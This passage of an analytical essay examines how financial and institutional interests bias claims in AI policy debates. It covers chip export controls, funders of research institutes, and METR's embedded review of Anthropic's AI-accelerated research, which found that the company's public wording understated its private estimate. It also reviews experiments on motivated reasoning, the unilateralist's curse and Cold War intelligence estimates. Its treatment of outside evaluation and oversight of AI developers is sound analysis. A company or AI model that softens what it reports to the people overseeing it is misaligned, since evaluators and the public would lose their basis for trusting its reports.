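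The Biden administration drew on a different circle of advisers. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who helped design its controls on chip exports, had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute in Washington. Chhabra has since testified to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic. The two administrations reached opposite views on chip exports, and each view suited the companies closest to the administration that held it. However, moving between government and industry is normal in a technical field, and an official may learn something true at a company.

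Research institutes depend on funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, funded both CSET and RAND. It paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that the foundation's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive works there and is married to the company's president. The foundation also helped pay for the 2022 forecasting tournament, and it employed Joe Carlsmith when he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe.

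The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. It has supported both institutes that shaped the case for chip controls and a publication that attacks the reasoning behind them, so it hasn't dictated the answers. But it may well have influenced which questions people study. The foundation cares about global catastrophes, and a researcher who expects AI to be an ordinary technology has less reason to apply for its money. When several of these institutes agree that AI could be catastrophic, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected institutes would be.

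### Opposite advice on chips

Nvidia and Anthropic both accept that America is in a race with China and should win it. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten controls on chip exports. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, sided with Nvidia. He argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

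Each company's advice fits its business. Nvidia loses customers in China under export controls. Anthropic buys chips, and the controls leave its Chinese competitors with fewer of them. Someone who knew only what each company sells could have guessed its position, so the fact that it holds that position is weak evidence about which policy is right.

The disagreement also shows that two people can accept the idea of a race and still disagree about whether export controls slow Chinese AI more than they encourage Chinese chipmaking. The estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 supports Anthropic's view for the next few years, and it is no less accurate because Anthropic cites it. But it doesn't show how much Huawei will produce in ten years if it has the Chinese market to itself.

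The contrast doesn't show that either company is insincere. People who expect AI to decide the balance of power are likely both to start an AI company and to want chips kept from a rival, so the same belief may explain both the business and the policy. Anthropic also has something to lose from its position. It is lobbying against Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. An industry group that represents Amazon, another large investor in Anthropic, has also opposed tighter controls.

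### An outside check on Anthropic

AI laboratories know things about their models that nobody else does, and outsiders can seldom compare what a laboratory publishes with what it knows. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had the chance to make that comparison in 2026.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

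The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a small staff survey was weak evidence.

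METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further and made its own estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results:

| Measure | Pace compared with before |
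|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old rate, so Anthropic's August wording may have been literally true. Anthropic was at fault for telling the public "not yet" while telling METR that the opposite was plausible.

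Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure, saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, but it may not be an exaggeration, though it looks like one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). More computing power also improves models, so to double overall progress, AI must speed up research by perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labor, their labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. As the easy discoveries run out, it must speed up by perhaps ten times.

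Anthropic has reasons both to emphasize its progress and to play it down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that progress is accelerating. But the same news may lead regulators to impose new rules, and crossing a threshold creates duties under the company's own policy. At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A reader who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate their progress would have adjusted the August figure in the wrong direction.

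METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Cotra points out that they cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. He wants Congress to see the full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

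An outsider would need to know the cause and the bottlenecks to judge whether superintelligence is close, which is the first premise of the case for hegemony. Anthropic gives competition as its reason for withholding them. The race between laboratories therefore makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it is justified.

### What embedded evaluators can correct

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By October, six METR employees had desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company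 they assess.

The terms for outside reviewers have improved. Under the earlier terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR interviewed staff and examined internal data between August and October for the assessment it published in November. It had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. A reviewer who compares a company's public statements with its private ones can correct a misleading summary, as METR did.

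Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that the arrangement can last. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors have power only because the law requires banks to admit them, and that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid employees with the same skills will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

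Gyges makes the case against METR in particular. METR had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic has thousands. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no cash from laboratories but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic can end METR's access to its models whenever it likes. METR also recently received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded.

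These are good reasons to want evaluators with legal powers. But Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with banks a malicious lie and in predicting that METR could not be a meaningful check. Two months later, METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic as it prepared to go public. METR also has an interest in alarming findings, since they make its work seem more necessary. It had just raised about $71 million in commitments, according to its *Updates*. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it didn't simply find what it was looking for.

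Even a fully independent evaluator inside Anthropic could not determine whether China is racing or whether an American lead would start a war. It could help test the fourth premise, that a close race makes developers careless, because internal records would show whether a company shortened its safety tests when a competitor was about to release a model, and whether that competitor was Chinese or American. METR's published assessments do not address this.

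### When laboratories ask to go slower

In July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). A simple theory of self-interest would predict the opposite request, since many of the signatories presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Amodei's call followed in September, and Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favorably.

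Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants governments to require every laboratory to do testing that Anthropic already does, and he wrote when Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, winning. Despite his fears, he did not delay the sale of shares. Amodei described a coordinated slowdown as possible "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If everyone slows down together, the leader stays in front and so gives up less than its rivals.

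The suspicion predates the slowdown. Fortune (2024) reported Vance's worry that large AI companies favored regulation because it would keep out newcomers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to get rules that would hurt open models, which anyone can download. David Sacks has made a similar accusation.

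These explanations may be right, but if calls for speed and calls for caution both count as proof of self-interest, they fit whatever a company does and predict nothing. It helps to look at what each company gives up when nobody else is bound to do the same. A company gives up little by signing a letter that asks governments to act, whereas Anthropic gave up something when it let METR in before a stock market listing. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

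Grace Werner's essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) suggests how sincere belief and financial interest can reinforce each other. She finds in Amodei's and Altman's early writings a deep conviction that whoever wins at AI takes everything. She also argues that rivalry with China is almost the only argument that wins support for public spending from both American parties. An executive who believes in the danger and needs the money can therefore make the same argument for both reasons.

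### The critics' interests

People who reject the case for hegemony also have interests. For nearly every belief in the debate, different people gain depending on whether the public accepts it.

| Belief | Who gains if people accept it | Who gains if they reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI is near | Laboratories raising money; safety groups seeking grants | Companies that want fewer rules |
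| China is racing to AGI | Military contractors; the Pentagon | Beijing; Nvidia |
| Chip controls protect America's lead | Anthropic | Nvidia; Chinese laboratories |
| AI may escape human control | Safety researchers; large companies, if strict rules keep others out | Developers of open models |

The table also lists Anthropic's accusers in the dispute over its warnings. Until 2025, LeCun led AI research at Meta, which released open models. Transformer describes Sacks as an investor in several technology companies, including Meta and Musk's AI company. A rule that burdened open models would have hurt Meta, whether or not Anthropic's fears were exaggerated.

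Campaign groups depend on donors who share their fears. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, received cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Two of the institute's members helped build the Leuven model. The model assumes that a country can pause and win without any risk of catastrophe, which favors pausing. But the equations are public, so a skeptic can replace that assumption and recalculate the result. Readers can't do that with METR's redacted evidence, although METR has less of a stake in the answer.

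Chinese officials gain if Americans believe China isn't racing. Washington might then relax its chip controls or slow down, giving Chinese companies time to catch up. Some of the evidence that China's aims are modest comes from the Chinese government. Transformer points out that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI, and quotes a state planning body that compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. These documents don't rule out a secret program, because a government with one would publish the same things.

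How China uses its computing power is better evidence of whether it has a national project to build AGI than what it publishes. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power under the state, which a serious project would require. Large data centers and chip purchases are hard to hide, and American intelligence agencies have strong reasons to look for them. Signs that Beijing had begun pooling computing power would be a stronger warning than another speech from either side.

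## How interest distorts judgement and how far to discount for it

The interests behind an estimate can distort it through four different processes.

| Process | What happens | Does the speaker believe the estimate? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Someone states an estimate they think is wrong | No | Compare private records with public statements |
| Motivated reasoning | Someone weighs the evidence in a way that favors the conclusion they want | Yes | See whether the estimate changes when the person's interest does |
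| Selection of believers | An organization attracts people who already hold a view | Yes | See whether they held it before they joined |
| Selection of estimates | Someone publishes the most favorable of several estimates | Perhaps | Look for the unpublished ones |

A single warning can involve all four distortions. Suppose a company announces that China will overtake America within two years. People who fear China were more likely to join the company. Its analysts may have dwelt on the evidence for a short timeline, and its policy staff may have picked the shortest of five forecasts. An executive may then have shortened it again, despite knowing that the shorter figure was wrong.

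### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

Motivated reasoning is harder to expose than lying because the person is sincere. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews decades of psychological research and proposes that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that a different wish might have led them to an equally good case for the opposite. People who want to believe they will do well academically, for example, may remember more of their successes than their failures.

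On Kunda's account, evidence limits how far people can deceive themselves. An executive can't easily come to believe that Huawei produces more computing power than Nvidia. He has far more freedom when he estimates how Beijing would behave if America were two years ahead, because he has almost no evidence that could contradict him. The choice between dominance and restraint depends on differences in risk, and these are mostly estimates of the second kind.

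The line between lying and self-deception isn't sharp. *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, by von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, reports from three experiments that people who played down the importance of a task they had failed also cheated on a set of math problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. Someone making a forecast about superintelligence has a similar excuse, since nobody can prove that an estimate of 20% should have been 10%.

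Kunda also discusses an old objection, that people may draw self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions fit what they already believed. An engineer who has watched AI models improve for ten years may expect rapid progress whether or not she owns shares in an AI company.

### Experiments with assigned roles

In most disputes people choose their own side, so it is hard to tell whether their side shaped their beliefs or the reverse. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues solved this by assigning sides at random. In their experiments, a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the motorcyclist and another the driver, and both read the same 27 pages about the case. Each predicts how much a real judge, given the same pages, awarded the motorcyclist, and earns a reward for coming close. The two then have 30 minutes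 to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes.

In the version of the experiment published in 1993, students playing the motorcyclist predicted that the judge would award, on average, $14,527 more than students playing the driver predicted. The judge had actually awarded $30,560. The students had little reason to lie about their predictions, because an honest prediction paid better.

A 1995 version varied when the students learned their roles. 28% of pairs failed to settle when students learned their roles before reading the case, compared with 6% when they learned them after reading it and making their predictions. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains the design by saying that people more easily interpret information in a biased way than change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

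Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. In about half the pairs, each student had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the smaller gap could not be distinguished from zero in a sample of that size. The share of pairs that settled rose from 65% to 96%. In earlier work, merely telling students about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

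Being assigned a side can bias even law students, who are trained to argue either one. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they acted out a Supreme Court hearing on insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one for the defendant and one playing a justice. In anonymous predictions afterwards, half of the government's lawyers expected the government to win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the justices.

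Most of these students had received their roles 40 minutes earlier or less, and a class that had five days to prepare was no more biased. Reminding some students that they were now giving their opinion as neutral observers had no detectable effect, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable one. The gap shows that at least one side was wrong, but not which one. It could also arise if 70% of the students had no bias at all.

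Spamann doubts that motive explains the bias, because the bias persisted after the role ended, when participants no longer had any reason to favor a side. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a similar result from other researchers, who gave people roles in a legal case and told them they would later help the judge write the opinion. The participants' own verdicts still leaned toward their assigned side.

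One explanation for the bias is that people more easily recall arguments they have already made. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by explaining how she can help the client succeed, and who must then judge whether the client will survive. An analyst who spends years writing the case for an American lead, or whose job is to argue for restraint, could come to believe that case more firmly in the same way, even without owning shares. A rule against owning shares, like the one Anthropic describes for its outside evaluators, removes the financial motive but not this effect.

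#### Replication and evidence from real negotiations

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still judge the replication successful, which seems generous. The original result is a poor guide to the size of the bias. Spamann's experiment is better evidence that roles change predictions, because it used a larger sample and found a gap in the same direction in all six semesters.

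*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study in which researchers asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. The average teacher salary was $27,633 in the districts that union presidents named and $26,922 in those that board presidents named. The difference is about 2.4% of a teacher's salary, while the two sides' last offers before a strike were typically 1% apart. Strikes had also been more common where the lists differed more. But the presidents were not randomly assigned to their sides, and people who think teachers are underpaid may be more likely to lead a union.

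### What disclosure does

Governments and journals usually deal with interests by requiring people to disclose them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. In their main experiment, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them suggestions.

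Advisers who were paid more when the volunteers' guesses were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if their interest was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. The volunteers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but by less than the advisers had added, so they guessed higher than when they didn't know of the interest.

A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examines two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Others feel morally free to exaggerate once they have given a warning.

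Other experiments have found results more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review the conflicting results. Some researchers argue that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers are often sincere, so listeners see no reason to discount their advice much.

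Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again, but gave advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can worsen the problem, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In the debate about AI, reputation can limit bias in a forecast that will soon be checked, such as one of next year's chip production, but it does little to limit bias in an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100.

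Disclosure still helps readers who know how to use it. A reader who learns that Nvidia wants to sell chips to China knows which way its advice may lean. The reader must then decide how much to discount that advice, and the experiments suggest that most people discount too little.

### Choosing among honest results

Drug research is the best-studied case of interest affecting professional work. A manufacturer can make the published evidence favor its drug without falsifying anything. It can compare the drug with a weak alternative, measure the outcome most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

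*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of medical research for the Cochrane Collaboration, combined 75 papers on how sponsorship relates to results. It found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked. If 50% of other studies were favorable, about 64% of sponsored ones would be. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results, although that finding comes from only six papers.

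The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference, so a reader who found no fault in any sponsored trial could still come away with too favorable a view of the drugs. But companies may also fund more promising drugs, which would produce some of the difference without any bias. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 papers compared the size of the benefit rather than whether there was one, and that their results were too varied to combine.

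Estimates about AI leave more room for choosing a method than drug trials do. For example, METR's different analyses of Anthropic's benchmark index ranged from a slight speed-up to nearly a tripling. A company that wanted to look fast or slow could pick a figure that suited it and honestly defend the method behind it.

Publishing only some estimates can distort a risk figure even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose the true chance of some outcome is 10%, and five unbiased teams estimate it with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of their five estimates will average about 16%, so someone who publishes only that one overstates the risk by about six points on average, without altering any estimate. Medical journals address the same problem by asking researchers to register trials before running them. A government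 could likewise ask a company to say in advance which forecasts it will commission, and to hand over all of them.

### Organizations of believers

Organizations can produce one-sided testimony even if nobody in them reasons badly or picks favorable figures. People who think powerful AI is near and will be good for the world are more likely to found AI companies or apply to them. If a later survey finds that nearly everyone at such a company holds these views, their agreement is mostly evidence of who applied.

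*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It by campaigners against superintelligence, makes this argument about AI laboratories. It points out that some people in 2015 expected aligning superintelligence to be very hard, and that none of them founded OpenAI. It also suggests that researchers now cite China as a reason to keep going, although they didn't give that reason when OpenAI began. That would fit motivated reasoning, in which people decide first and justify the decision later. But Altman reportedly warned officials about China only two years after OpenAI was founded, so the argument isn't as recent as the essay implies. Even if researchers did adopt it late, it could still be sound.

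The same selection affects the campaigners. People who think AI will probably kill everyone are more likely to write essays against it, and people who think the danger is remote rarely join groups that try to prevent it.

Timing can help separate selection from motivated reasoning. If a person predicted powerful AI years before joining a laboratory, the salary didn't cause the belief. That prediction deserves as much weight as any other informed person's. However, if a thousand colleagues joined because they agreed with it, their agreement adds less than a thousand times that weight.

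#### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, researchers at Oxford, described a related danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone, whoever takes it tends to be the one who most overestimates its value.

Suppose building a dangerous AI system is worth −1 to the world, and that five companies could build it. Each company estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single company will wrongly think the project worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

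$$1 - (1 - 0.159)^5 \approx 0.58$$

So the system gets built about 58% of the time, even though everyone means well and a typical company judges correctly that it shouldn't be built. With ten companies the figure is 82%. If the companies instead had to follow a majority vote, they would build it only about 3% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an actor in this position give weight to the judgement of the others before acting alone. If four capable rivals have looked at the same project and declined, that is evidence that the fifth is mistaken. But rivals may decline because they lack money or fear the law, and in that case their refusal is weak evidence about whether the project is good.

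The 58% figure also holds only if the companies make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same papers and hire from the same universities, they will often be wrong together. In the extreme case where all five always make the same errors, the chance that anyone builds the system falls back to 16%, but a vote then offers no protection.

The curse can also lead to too much caution. If a treaty worth +1 needs five signatures and governments make the same kinds of errors in judging it, at least one will refuse to sign 58% of the time. The danger comes from letting the most mistaken participant decide for everyone, whether by acting or by blocking. In a race toward superintelligence, the most optimistic company or state can usually start alone, so even a leader with no financial interest should expect its own estimate of the benefits is probably too high.

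### How far to move

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a claim. This requires estimating how likely the source would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false. Lying, motivated reasoning and both kinds of selection all raise the chance of hearing the claim when it is false.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that American dominance is needed to avoid disaster, and then asks an expert, who will answer yes or no. The percentages in the table are invented.

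| The expert | Says "needed" if it is | Says "needed" if it isn't | Official's belief after "needed" | After "not needed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, with little interest | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Well informed, with a strong interest | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Gives the same answer whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

For the expert with a strong interest, the calculation is

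$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27$$

The official should therefore raise their confidence that dominance is needed from 20% to 27% on this expert's word, and to 69% on the word of the equally well-informed expert with little interest. Neither answer should lower it. Someone who concludes that chip controls must be useless because Anthropic supports them assumes that Anthropic is more likely to support useless controls than useful ones.

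Statements against an expert's interest are stronger evidence than statements that serve it. If the expert with a strong interest says that dominance isn't needed, the official's belief should fall from 20% to 6%. The official can apply this only by knowing which answer serves the expert, which isn't always obvious, as with Anthropic's reports on the speed of its own research.

Repetition can mislead in the same way as a single interested source. If five independent experts with strong interests all say that dominance is needed, the official's belief should rise to about 65%, but it should stay at 27% if all five are repeating the same briefing. Much of the testimony in Washington is closer to a repeated briefing, because many of the witnesses have ties to the same companies and funders.

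#### Experts who know the most

The people with the strongest interests often have the best information. Suppose an AI company's scientist would call dominance necessary 90% of the time when it is and 45% of the time when it isn't. An academic with no stake but little knowledge would call it necessary 55% of the time when it is and 45% of the time when it isn't. An official who thinks there is a 20% chance that dominance is necessary should raise that to 33% if the scientist says it is, but only to 23% if the academic does. A government that excludes everyone with an interest could therefore be left with impartial advisers who know little.

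A laboratory's staff know how their models behave in tests, but that gives them no special knowledge of how Chinese leaders would react to an American lead. On that subject, they may have a stake in the answer and also be poorly informed.

#### When the discount is motivated

How far to discount is also a judgement, and people can bias it toward the answer they want. If the official thinks the interested expert would say "needed" in 30% of the cases where that was false, the expert's word raises the official's belief to 43%. If the official puts that figure at 80%, the belief rises only to 22%. An official can find reasons for the higher figure if they dislike the idea of dominance, or for the lower one if they favor it.

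Researchers have found motivated reasoning even in scientists' careful judgements of evidence, according to *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Discover's interview with Dan Kahan, who studies how people assess risk. Kahan warns that people may see it only in those who disagree with them, like the students who expected bias in their opponents but not in themselves.

A partial safeguard is to set the discount before hearing a source's claim, and to apply the same discount to sources on both sides with similar interests. Kunda reports experiments in which people who expected to have to justify their judgements reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A reader who takes 30 points off a chipmaker's claim about exports should be ready to justify a smaller deduction for a campaign group that depends on alarmed donors.

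### Motives and arguments

Critics of this approach can object that it is a fallacy to attack a claim over the motives of whoever makes it, since someone profiting from a claim doesn't make it false.

The objection is right about arguments but not about testimony. Someone who accepts testimony relies on the speaker's word, so it matters how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. If others can check an argument's premises, the listener can rely on those instead. For example, anyone with the necessary data can test the estimate of Huawei's chip output without trusting Anthropic.

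Most policy papers mix checkable figures with judgements. Anthropic's paper, for example, includes both figures on chips and judgements about authoritarian leadership. A careful reader would check the figures and discount the judgements only as far as they depend on trusting Anthropic.

A writer's interest in a conclusion gives readers a reason to look for missing premises. On Kunda's account, a motivated reasoner builds a case from statements that may all be true and leaves out others, so checking each statement won't reveal the omission. Pointing out the motive doesn't show what was left out, so the critic has to supply it, for example evidence that export controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking, and let others check that too.

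The experiment with the motorcyclist suggests another way to find omissions. A government could require everyone who submits evidence on AI policy to list the main weaknesses in their own case. Unlike the business students, companies would have a reason to list only trivial ones. But leaving out an obvious weakness would at least embarrass them.

### From students to governments

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, and the participants had little at stake. The heads of AI companies have far more to gain from being believed and more to lose from being wrong. They can hire critics and gather better evidence, and the largest rewards may come from judging the technology correctly. It isn't clear whether to expect a larger or smaller bias in them than in students.

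Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience reduces this bias. A lawyer who loses after expecting to win can blame an unfair judge, and may need many such defeats before suspecting their own judgement. Studies of practicing lawyers have found that their predictions lean toward their own side, although Spamann notes that these lawyers chose which side to work for. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe or great-power war get even less feedback than lawyers, because they may never see any of their forecasts settled.

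Companies and states also form their judgements through many people. A ministry can become overconfident because it promotes officials who bring welcome news, even if each official reports honestly. Rival departments can correct one another, or they may all depend on the same contractor for information. None of the experiments modeled these processes. The drug studies come closer because they concern real companies with large sums at stake, but nobody can run a trial of dominance the way regulators can order a new trial of a drug.

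The research is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. People's judgements tend to shift toward the side they represent or are paid by, often without dishonesty, and warnings alone do little to stop this. Neither the 30-point gap among law students nor the factor of 1.27 for drug studies can be applied to a chief executive's estimate of the chance of war. A better basis for the discount would be the accuracy of earlier claims by people in similar positions.

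## How earlier security estimates by interested parties turned out

Since the 1930s, people with something to gain have often warned the American government about a rival's weapons or plans. Archives, inspectors and defectors later showed that some of their estimates were far too high and others were too low.

| Estimate | Who made it | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany might build an atomic bomb first (1939–44) | Physicists, many of them refugees | Germany never had a working reactor | Over two years behind America |
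| First Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953 (July 1949) | US intelligence | Test in August 1949 | Nearly four years too late |
| War with the Soviet Union nearly certain (1945–54) | Some officers, officials and scientists | No direct war | Wrong outcome |
| About 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960 (1956) | US intelligence, led by the Air Force | Fewer than 200 | At least 4 times too high |
| 500 Soviet long-range missiles in 1960 (1957) | Air Force | 2 to 4 | At least 125 times too high |
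| About 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 (1976) | Team B | About 235 | 2 times too high |
| A limited Soviet biological weapons program (1970s–80s) | Western intelligence | Tens of thousands of staff | Missed the scale |
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons (2002) | US intelligence | No stockpiles | Wrong on the main point |

### Two atomic bombs

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled the Nazis, had drafted most of it. The refugee scientists had little money to gain from the warning, but they badly wanted Hitler to lose, and they knew almost nothing about German progress. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the American research, told Roosevelt that there might be a race but that he had no indication of how far the Germans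 had got. By then the German army had given up on having a bomb in time for the war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* calls the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, a race against "supposed" German efforts.

In November 1944 an American team searching captured offices in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. When Germany surrendered, its physicists had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group had managed in Chicago in December 1942. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, who left at the end of 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit because the original reason for the work no longer applied.

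The physicists were right that a bomb was possible but wrong about the race with Germany. They were experts on nuclear fission but had no special knowledge of what the German government would decide.

American leaders then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but they needed only four. His estimate made his own organization look good. He had counted on Western control of the best uranium ore, and American analysts did not know how much Soviet spies had learned.

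### Bombers and missiles

At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet bombers flew past the foreign guests, turned round out of sight and flew past again, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. The American forecasts that followed led the Eisenhower administration to speed up production of the B-52 bomber. Congress also gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than the president had requested.

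Attention soon moved to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. By the end of the year, the Air Force was predicting 500 Soviet ICBMs for 1960 and the CIA was predicting 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that favored the Soviets, although the United States was actually ahead.

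American agencies completed a joint estimate in February 1960 that was lower but still far too high. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, Bird and Bird reproduce the estimate's forecasts alongside the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| Middle of | Most agencies | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
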